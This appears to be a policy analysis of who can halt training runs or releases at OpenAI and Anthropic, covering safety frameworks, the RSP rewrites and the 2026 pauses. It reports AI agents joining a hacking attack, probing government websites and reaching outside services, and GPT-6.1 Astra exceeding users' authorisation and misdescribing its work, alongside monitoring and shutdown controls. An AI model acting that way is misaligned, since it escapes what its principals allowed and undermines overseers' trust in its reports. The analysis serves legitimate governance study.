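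A company could try to get both benefits by having specialists work beside the engineers but report to a manager outside the operational teams. The spokesperson describes a similar arrangement, in which the research leaders all report to Jain. The value of this arrangement depends on whom Jain reports to. If safety is now part of research, she presumably reports to someone whose main job is to produce better models, and a dispute between safety and research would go to that person first.

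OpenAI still showed some restraint after the reorganisation. In early August it slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached what the company calls a critical threshold. TNW notes that OpenAI had not said who made that decision. Former Preparedness staff may have supplied the evidence, in which case the slowdown is a poor guide to how the new structure will perform. But it is some evidence that people at OpenAI could still hold a model back after the team was split up.

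### Rewriting the promise

A safety team can keep its staff, its computers and its place in the company and still lose if leaders change the commitment it is meant to enforce. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the best-documented example. Its first version, in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are numbered tiers of increasing danger that require increasingly strict safeguards. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it had a model at ASL-3, so that it would know the next level's danger signs before it needed to look for them.

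In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which are meant for models that could substantially help someone obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company's modelling suggested a user might be able to synthesise something like Covid. Anthropic had updated its policy shortly before the release, and Obsolete found that the current version no longer contained the promise about ASL-4.

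Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise was more specific because it also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the threshold. The main list of past versions did not mention the promise's removal, although a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it.

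Anthropic seems to have weakened this promise while strengthening its actual safeguards. It applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without being certain that the model needed them. That might satisfy someone who cares only about what the company did with that model, but a safety team that wanted the ASL-4 tests ready in advance could no longer cite the original promise.

The change in February 2026 was much larger. Semafor explains that under the old policy, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model was safe. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge and allowed more flexible responses. A board member wrote that the company should avoid binding itself in advance. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

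The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published a long criticism of the decision. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he also summarizes the argument of Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change and had joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments. Karnofsky thinks the strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake, and he prefers aspirational goals. In a mixed review of its own policy, Anthropic credited it with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, but not with producing agreement on how dangerous particular models were.

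The argument about competitors has some force, because the public might be no safer if Anthropic paused and a less careful company took the lead. But the old policy already dealt with part of this problem. Zvi quotes a clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. On Zvi's reading, Anthropic is now willing to cross such a threshold first, unless other companies have explicitly committed not to. The old clause covered rivals that were already ahead, so they don't explain this change. The better argument is that rivals close behind would catch up during a pause, and people can reasonably disagree about how much a few months' lead improves safety.

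Zvi objects that other people had relied on Anthropic's pledge. He argues that breaking it makes agreements between companies, and between companies and governments, harder to reach, and that Anthropic should bear the consequences even if the decision was right. He does not say the company should have kept a pledge it thought harmful, and he thanks it for announcing the change in advance, which he considers far better than breaking the pledge quietly or editing it just before a release. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who takes a similar view. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic should never have published it, but he still holds the company accountable for breaking it.

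The main effect on the safety team is a change in what it has to prove. Under the old pledge, it could stop a training run by showing that the model had reached the threshold and that nobody could be sure it was safe. Zvi thinks Anthropic now decides by asking whether its own arguments seem reasonable and whether the benefits exceed the risks. If so, the team has to persuade leaders that the danger outweighs the disadvantage of falling behind. That judgment is commercial and political as well as technical, and the company can reject the team's case without breaking a promise.

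He also suspects that Anthropic was mostly deciding this way before it changed the policy. If he is right, the safety team lost less with version 3.0 than the wording suggests, because the old pledge already gave the team little protection.

### Can an internal right protect a promise that leaders may amend?

A veto over launches does not solve this problem, because leaders who can change the conditions for a launch can remove the grounds for refusing it. The company could also give the safety team a veto over changes to those conditions, but if that veto depended on the chief executive's word, it would have the weakness that Baker and colleagues describe. In 2025, Anthropic cited a firmer arrangement, in which its board had to approve policy changes after consulting a separate trust. This stops the chief executive from deciding alone, but it does not give the decision to the safety team.

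An unbreakable promise would not always be desirable either. OpenAI loosened its criteria for calling the police by amending its rules, and few people would want a procedure that prevented that. A company could make it harder to weaken a commitment than to strengthen one, but someone would have to decide which of the two each amendment did. Anthropic and Obsolete could not agree on that even for a single sentence about ASL-4.

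A company could also bar amendments that apply to a model already in testing. This would have stopped the fictional company from adding "where practicable" two days before its launch. It probably wouldn't have changed Anthropic's two cases. Anthropic says it changed how the levels worked seven months before Claude Opus 4 came out, and version 3.0 removed a pledge about pauses in general rather than one that was holding up a particular release.

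Internal rules can make a commitment harder to amend by making the amendment visible. Few people noticed that Anthropic had dropped the ASL-4 promise until a journalist compared the versions, whereas the company announced that it was dropping the pause pledge and drew criticism at once. A safety team with the right to early notice of amendments, and to publish its own view of them, could make quiet changes much harder, but it could not prevent a change that leaders were willing to defend in public.

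Zvi suggests that a company whose commitment depends on what others do should say so when it makes the commitment. A pledge to pause only if the other leading developers also pause would have sounded weaker in 2023, and might have persuaded fewer companies to write their own policies. But Anthropic's safety team would have known from the start that it could not count on the company to stop alone.

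## Who can stop a training run or a release under the companies' own rules?

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision on whether to release a model. An appendix to the company's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out this power. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It deals only with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

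The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, advises the chief executive. Before a release, staff test what the model can do and send the group a report. The group judges whether the model has reached the High level, where it could significantly increase an existing risk, or the Critical level, where it could create a new kind of risk. If it has reached either, the group also assesses a report on the safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions. OpenAI says the group will try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

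OpenAI's management can reject the advisory group's advice. It can also decide without the group's participation, because the group has no power to "filibuster". This clause keeps the group from blocking a launch indefinitely by never finishing its review, but a deadline for the review would have done that too and still guaranteed the group a hearing. The group should at least know about a launch, because the test report is compulsory for every model the framework covers. But no rule prevents the chief executive from launching before the group replies.

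The chief executive, or the same delegate, also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, and management may reappoint them. OpenAI presents the short terms as a way to bring in fresh perspectives, but they also let management drop a persistent objector without dismissing anyone.

### Appeals and records at OpenAI

OpenAI's board of directors can reverse a decision by management or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but the *Preparedness Framework* gives the power to reverse decisions to the board, not the committee. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

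On paper, OpenAI has one more step above the chief executive than the fictional company had. But the framework does not give the Safety Advisory Group a right to take a disagreement to the board, and management has no stated duty to tell the board when it rejects the group's advice. The committee is entitled to "visibility into processes", which could mean anything from a full list of disputed launches to an annual presentation. It could learn about most disagreements by asking good questions, but might hear about very few if it waits for management to raise them.

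OpenAI promises to keep the reports the group receives and to record the group's decision and reasoning, but it does not promise to record management's reasons for disagreeing. It says it will publish its reasons for going ahead with major releases, but it need not include any recommendation from the group to wait.

Employees may, however, request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with some exceptions for highly sensitive information. If the group advised against a launch that went ahead, an employee who read the summary would know that management had overruled the group. This depends on somebody thinking to ask, but the right is unusual and puts little burden on the company. Any employee can also report a suspected breach of the framework, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate such reports.

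As with launches, the group makes a recommendation on amendments to the framework and management decides. Management can also lower the required safeguards if another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without equivalent protection. To do so, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The framework has no disclosure requirement this strict for when management rejects the group's advice about a particular model.

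### Which stages OpenAI's framework covers

The framework is clearest about release. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to offer to outsiders, and any significant change that makes the existing safety reports outdated. The fictional product team's decision to loosen a filter on 31 May would probably have counted as such a change, but the team would have had to recognise this and say so.

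The rules cover internal deployment more narrowly. OpenAI's framework includes agents that only its own staff use if they are significant and represent "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". The fictional engineer might honestly have believed that his trial in March met neither condition. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision, an authority it has on few other matters. It can decide only if someone tells it about the question.

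During training, the framework applies if OpenAI's own forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. The company then chooses when during training to assess the model. Adding simulated break-ins to the training tasks, as the fictional training team did in February, would not by itself require a review.

Under its main rule for stopping development, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this rule would let OpenAI resume development once it had written the standard. But elsewhere the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so to follow the whole text OpenAI would also have to build them.

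This rule may give the Safety Advisory Group more influence than its advisory status suggests, because the group determines whether a model has crossed a threshold. If it finds that a model is at the Critical level, the framework itself requires a halt. To continue, management would have to dispute the finding, amend the framework or break it, all of which are harder to explain than declining advice. Since management makes "all final decisions", it might claim the right to replace the group's finding with its own, but the text is unclear on whether it has that right.

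OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. By August 2026 it thought Astra, its next model, might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. No rewritten version seems to have appeared by December, so the April 2025 text is apparently still in force. By then OpenAI had tightened its practices a great deal, but it had done so through announcements, without updating the framework, which sets out who decides.

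A second policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, fills some of the gaps. OpenAI wrote it to comply with laws in California and the European Union, and published it on 28 May 2026. It covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so it applies to many events too small for the *Preparedness Framework*. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. The company must also document why it considers the risk acceptable.

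The newer policy does not change who decides, and refers readers to the appendix of the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach when it announced the new policy. The new policy covers internal deployment only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. Material changes to the new policy go to the Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI must publish its reasons for them within 30 days.

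The policy also describes an incident response plan with procedures for judging an incident's severity and "notifying appropriate internal teams". OpenAI published this description two days after one of its teams first saw agents using the improvised message board. Some kind of notice procedure therefore existed on paper well before the July attack.

### What "may be reviewed" leaves optional

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. This improves on the *Preparedness Framework* because coverage no longer depends on whether an internal agent is significant enough. The fictional engineer's trial would have needed a review simply because staff were going to use the model for practical work.

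The wording is weaker on who must be involved. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed with" the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. Read literally, this makes consulting the group optional, and perhaps the committee's oversight too. Whoever makes a determination would then also decide whether to send it for review. If that person leads the research team that wants to advance the model, the team would decide when its own work gets reviewed.

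A more innocent explanation may be that OpenAI meant only to let smaller steps go ahead without a report to the group, since the *Preparedness Framework* still requires one before a major release. A company that moves many models and updates between stages could not sensibly send them all to the same few leaders. But OpenAI could have listed the steps that always require the group, such as the first internal deployment of any model more capable than the last. Without such a list, an employee could cite the word "may" to justify not consulting the group.

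### Stopping a run in an emergency

The staff who receive alerts can act much faster than any of these bodies. OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the rule applies when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success). After 7 August, OpenAI extended it to all use of Astra with tools.

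This is close to a stop right, and it improves on the practice in June because an unresolved doubt now leads to a pause. But the rule is triggered by an alert from the monitoring system, and it gives no obvious authority to an employee who notices something the system has missed, as the team that saw the message board in May apparently did. The reported rule also leaves open what happens if the research team calls an alert false and the safety team disagrees.

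OpenAI also allows 30 minutes for issuing the alert, so a run could continue for an hour even if everyone met their targets. Once someone gives a stop order, OpenAI says a system called the Control Room can halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds. It acts through the systems that run the models, so it works even if a research project hasn't built its own way to shut down. Nearly all the delay now comes from detecting the problem and deciding what to do, so the authority to give the order matters more than further improvements to the shutdown system.

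In September OpenAI proposed removing some of that delay. Its guidelines for reinforcement learning recommend a priority alert that pages the person on call and automatically pauses the affected run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Halting an expensive run is an uncomfortable decision for a junior employee on call at night. If the run paused automatically, the employee would only have to decide whether to restart it, and could leave that decision to someone more senior.

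The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI described safety cases as "an aspirational north star", but by November it listed them among the processes it had introduced. In September, the company said it was still working on a framework to codify these practices.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the models it covers, according to Help Net Security. Management is responsible for resourcing the *Preparedness Framework*, so the people who decide on launches also decide how much monitoring to fund.

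### Anthropic's chief executive, board and trust

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish regular Risk Reports on its models. Each report must explain whether Anthropic believes the benefits of training or deploying the models justify the risks. The latest version of the policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July and is the fifth since February 2026.

In a detailed reading of version 3.0, Zvi says that major advances in capability must pass "veto points" with the CSO (presumably the chief science officer), the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its board. Anthropic does not list removing these veto points among its changes for versions 3.1 to 3.3.

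If each of the four can refuse on its own, Anthropic has given people outside management a power that OpenAI's framework does not give to anyone below the full board. Zvi does not say in his summary that each can, and a "veto point" could also mean a stage at which the four must give their views before the board decides. The power would also depend heavily on who judges whether an advance is big enough to count. A chief executive who thought a new model was only a modest improvement might not take it to the trust.

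Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also relied on a Responsible Scaling Officer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces the commitment to appoint one from the first version to version 2.2, in which Anthropic promised to maintain the position as one of several measures for putting the policy into effect. Zvi does not include the officer in his list of veto points. This does not show that Anthropic abolished the role, and one person could hold it alongside a post on the list. But an officer whose main duty is to the policy would have less reason to approve a risky launch than a scientist who also helps build the models.

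Anthropic (2026) expanded the trust's role on 29 April. The trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and it must receive regular briefings. The power to approve reviewers makes it harder for the company to choose someone likely to be lenient. The briefings give notice to people outside management and are more definite than the "visibility" that OpenAI promises its committee, although Anthropic could still decide what to put in them.

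None of these three powers lets the trust stop a release. The trust could learn that the safety team was worried about a model and ask for a second opinion, but the company could release the model before that opinion arrived. The trust could later use its influence over the board's membership, but replacing directors is a slow way to resolve a dispute about one model.

Leaders who want to stop a training run or a release have the authority to do so. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy clarified that the company may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November the company paused the general release of new advanced models. This freedom is of little use to a safety team whose leaders want to go ahead, because the team cannot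 invoke it.

### What Anthropic's staff can hold the company to

Since dropping its pause pledge, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. One recommendation is that, once AI can automate research, companies should be able to stop even their chief executive from bypassing the rules on how staff use models. Few proposals would do more to protect a safety team from a chief executive.

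Zvi goes further and argues that nothing in the new policy is really a commitment, since Anthropic can change it at any time. That seems too strong, because any company can amend a voluntary policy, and staff can quote the text until it does. Anthropic still says that it will maintain or improve the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4, and an employee who saw someone switch them off would have a clear breach to report. By contrast, Anthropic says that the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public plan for safety work, are "not hard commitments" but targets against which it will grade itself in public.

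Employees can report breaches under a separate non-compliance policy, which also prohibits retaliation. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026 and published the new version in March. The revision added more ways to report and an informal way to ask whether something might be a violation. Being able to ask could help someone like the fictional engineer on duty, who did not know that a model's use of an old password triggered a promise to report. Asking a question is easier than making an accusation, and it would still have alerted somebody who knew the rule.

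Such a channel works best when the promises are precise. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the promised three-month interval ended, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

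The review was candid, and the explanation is reasonable. But anyone could confirm a three-day delay, while an employee would find it much harder to show that Anthropic had broken a promise to make a "strong argument" for safety, because a colleague could judge the same argument to be stronger. A framework that relies more on judgement therefore produces fewer breaches to report, even if the company takes the same risks.

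Anthropic is also planning a safeguard that does not depend on anyone reporting a problem. It plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from its published principles. It calls this "eyes on everything". If this works, a safety team could find out about a decision like the one in March without the engineer's help, but someone with the authority to act on the logs would still have to read them.

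The table compares the two companies' written rules. The entry on Anthropic's veto points rests on Zvi's reading of version 3.0.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives advice? | The Safety Advisory Group | Outside reviewers comment on Risk Reports; versions up to 2.2 also provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate | On major advances, the chief science officer, chief executive, board and trust all have "veto points" |
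| Who can reverse the decision? | The board | The board and the trust, if their veto points allow it |
| Is training covered? | At the Critical level, or if forecasts suggest a severe risk; alerts can also trigger a pause | Yes, in Risk Reports |
| Is internal deployment covered? | Significant new agents; since November, a safety review before any model enters this stage | Yes, including the risk of sabotage by models that the company itself relies on |
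| Is release covered? | Yes, for every frontier model | Yes, in Risk Reports |
| Is notice mandatory? | Test reports must go to the advisory group for covered models; otherwise review by the group "may" happen | The trust must receive regular briefings |
| Must the company record an overruling? | It must record the group's advice and reasons, but not expressly management's reasons for rejecting them | Risk Reports must give the company's reasoning and, according to Zvi, review past decisions |

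### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including these four. The researchers scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, they gave every company a score, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement.

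Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had the lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent overall and 20 per cent for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them.

Most of the companies leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto, and use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. The researchers also looked for a senior executive dedicated to managing risk. Only Anthropic's framework described something similar in detail, and it scored 75 per cent. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a related role without describing it properly. Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI earned no marks on this criterion. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors, who could check whether staff had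 followed the rules without relying on reports from the teams concerned.

A company with a low score may still have these arrangements, because the researchers scored what companies had written down, and they acknowledge that practice may differ. Microsoft or Google, for example, could have experienced risk committees that their AI frameworks barely mention. The study also measured whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, so a company could earn marks for stating clearly that its chief executive decides, even if the chief executive is free to ignore the safety team.

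Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that came first, including the version that promised a Responsible Scaling Officer. The new policy might score lower for firm conditions on development and higher for outside review. OpenAI has apparently kept the same *Preparedness Framework*, so its governance scores should still apply, but they don't cover the legal framework OpenAI added in May or the stage reviews it announced in November.

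The researchers also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 75 per cent for governance. That is 55 points above the median, the widest gap in any part of the study. One explanation they suggest is that governance can borrow from other industries, whereas parts of AI risk analysis still need new methods. Companies could improve their decision rights substantially by copying rules that their competitors have already published. For example, OpenAI could promise its board committee regular briefings like those the trust receives, and Anthropic could let employees see the safety advice behind each launch.

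## Who decided the pauses and cancelled releases of 2026?

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, held back finished models and postponed new ones. Their leaders had the authority to do all of this. It is harder to tell whether they were following a rule, accepting advice or giving way to their own safety staff, because the companies rarely say more in their announcements than that "we" decided.

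### OpenAI's summer pauses

After discovering its part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, gives the fullest account of what followed. The company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked the paused work case by case. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

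OpenAI does not credit any team with asking for these pauses. The attack may have made the need to pause so obvious that nobody had to argue for it. In early August, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). His remark shows that the slowdown was deliberate, but not who proposed it.

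Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, came closest to describing who had the authority to stop work. She said that staff could not proceed until their work met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The fictional company had promised something similar for launches, but its chief executive ignored the promise. OpenAI seems to have kept to its requirement. But Glaese's job covers research as well as safety, so her remark does not show whether safety staff could have imposed the requirement on a research team with powerful supporters.

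OpenAI cites no existing rule that required the two-week pause. The main rule on stopping development in its *Preparedness Framework* concerns models at the Critical level, and the company wrote in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. Its leaders seem to have stopped the training because they thought it wise, in which case they could have chosen one week or none. The company says meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it quantifies only the extra computing power for monitoring.

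### The slowdown and release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that, based on its own tests, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Axios reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its written *Preparedness Framework* required. OpenAI compared the decision with its response in June 2025, when it added safeguards and testing as its models approached the framework's High level for biology. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay, which suggests that the government had not ordered it.

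The rule still left OpenAI's leaders a lot of freedom. Read strictly, the framework requires a halt once a model is at the Critical level, and in August OpenAI said only that Astra might be. It let work that met the stricter security requirements continue. On 1 September, OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level and, in the same post, declared the safeguards good enough for release, so the duty to halt may never have taken effect. OpenAI can be seen as having acted before it had to, but the episode also shows that whoever decides when to make a finding controls when the duty begins. The framework assigns the finding to the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI does not say in the post when the group made it.

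The first customers got Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the slowdown was announced, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI had not published an earlier launch date, so outsiders can't work out how long the delay was.

The evidence for releasing the model was substantial. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the July attack, Sol targeted the surrounding security systems 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour. About one trick in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, and OpenAI relies on further filters and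 monitoring to catch those.

The Safety Advisory Group should also have made a recommendation on the release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* mentions neither the group nor the board's Safety and Security Committee, so the post doesn't show whether the group supported the release, attached conditions to it or was overruled.

The limits on access suggest that somebody did ask for conditions on the release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the most powerful hacking functions to a small group of trusted testers, although it acknowledged that this would obstruct some legitimate security work. If safety staff wanted that restriction, they changed the launch without stopping it, and a list of cancelled releases would not show their influence.

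### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after its monitoring software detected a model in training reaching an outside chatbot on 20 September. It resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The pause therefore lasted at most eleven days.

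KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the same pause to a different problem, agents unexpectedly probing government websites. Both explanations may be right, since OpenAI was dealing with the two problems within days of each other.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule on unresolved alerts could explain why staff stopped the affected run, but not why the company stopped training other models too. Someone more senior probably decided on the wider pause, but it is not clear who, or whether the safety team had asked for it.

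On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, after the Wall Street Journal reported the decision. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them accurately what it had done. Jain said there was a trade-off, because a model that is careful about its limits may give up too easily when a task gets difficult, and GPT-6.1 was better than its predecessors at persisting.

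OpenAI's decision to hold back the next version of Astra is the best evidence from the company that a safety judgement can stop a product. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised Astra for staying within its authorised scope, and it held back the next version for failing to do so. The standard was probably more than a formality, since one version met it and the next did not.

But the decision may not have required anyone to overrule the product team. A model that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes its work is a bad product, so the people responsible for selling it could have opposed the launch for their own reasons. The timing was also awkward. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had disclosed its models' activity on government websites a few days before, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the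 next day. CBS News does not say whether Jain made the decision or explained someone else's.

OpenAI may still release GPT-6.1 Astra. In November it cited the model as an example of one it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, which sounds more like a delay than a cancellation. OpenAI has not said how much revenue it gave up.

### What Anthropic delayed

On 30 November Amodei announced several delays at once, and press accounts differ on what the six-week delay applied to. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes it as a delay to a release. The Associated Press, in a report carried by the television station WPXI, describes it as a delay to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. Amodei's post on X supports the Associated Press account. He wrote that Anthropic had "delayed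 pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks" (reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026).

The passage that Johnson quotes from Amodei's essay describes two other measures. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Anthropic therefore delayed training, releases and internal deployment, but the six-week figure applies only to training.

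Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. He said no specific incident or concern prompted the decision. WPXI and Johnson mention no recommendation from Anthropic's safety team, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust. Amodei may not have needed a recommendation, because Anthropic's policy allows it to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

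Safety staff probably had more to do with the pause in releases. Amodei wrote that "we found" the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models, so somebody had tested them and reported a shortcoming. If the people who test safeguards also recommended holding back the models, then a safety team objected and got its way. Anthropic has not said who recommended the pause or announced when it will end.

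Amodei called the six weeks "substantial", because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI reports that METR thought Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that holds, a six-week delay now gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between the middle of October and 18 November. Anthropic had joined the stock market eleven days before the announcement, and its shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day, so investors either did not mind the delay or were reacting to something else.

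Anthropic had also temporarily halted external cyber evaluations and its higher-risk training during the summer. The public record does not establish who requested or ordered the halt.

A delay from February 2025 is much better documented. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, relates that members of the safety team warned Amodei shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own models, and Amodei was completing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

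Amodei called the decision "painful". No public incident had forced it. The safety policy of the time supported the safety team, since it required Anthropic to weaken or postpone a dangerous model if it could not apply the stricter safeguards immediately. But the team still had to convince the chief executive, and the account does not suggest that the team could have stopped the launch if he had disagreed.

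### The 14-day wait

Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, staff may not use the model for research on future models, although safety work is exempt. The wait gives people time to study the model before using it to build its successor.

This protects a safety team in a different way from a pause, because nobody has to object for it to take effect. The fictional safety team had five days for tests that would take twelve, and fourteen would have been enough. (Anthropic's wait covers the use of a model for research rather than its launch, so it would not have helped with that particular deadline.)

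The wait depends on whether a model advances the frontier and whether a project counts as safety work. If research leaders make both judgements, they could avoid much of the delay. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend it. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter as long, and it is unclear whether its safety team could extend it.

It may not be a firm rule yet either. Johnson describes it as something Anthropic will experiment with. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the company's recent actions first steps, which he hopes "to formalize over time".

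### Could the leaders have decided otherwise?

| Decision | Source of the concern | Who decided | Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack | Not named | None cited | Resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI held its largest run | The attack, and early results on Astra | Not named | New security and safety requirements | Restarted on 28 August |
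| OpenAI slowed Astra, then released it | Its own tests | Not named | *Preparedness Framework* | Released from 3 September, with limits |
| OpenAI paused training after 20 September | A monitoring system | Not named | The 30-minute rule, for the affected run only | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on staying within scope | Not named; the head of safety systems gave the reasons | An internal standard for release | Still held back on 18 November |
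| Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Anthropic paused general releases | Weak misuse classifiers | Not named; announced by Amodei | None cited | No end date |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining | No specific incident | Not named; announced by Amodei | None cited | Due to start in January |

Safety staff may have gained real power to stop work during these months. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI's teams now have the 30-minute rule, and that the company requires an approved safety case for research with AI agents and can stop such work centrally. Glaese described requirements that held up research until it met them. The head of safety systems, not a lawyer or a spokesperson, gave the reasons for withholding GPT-6.1.

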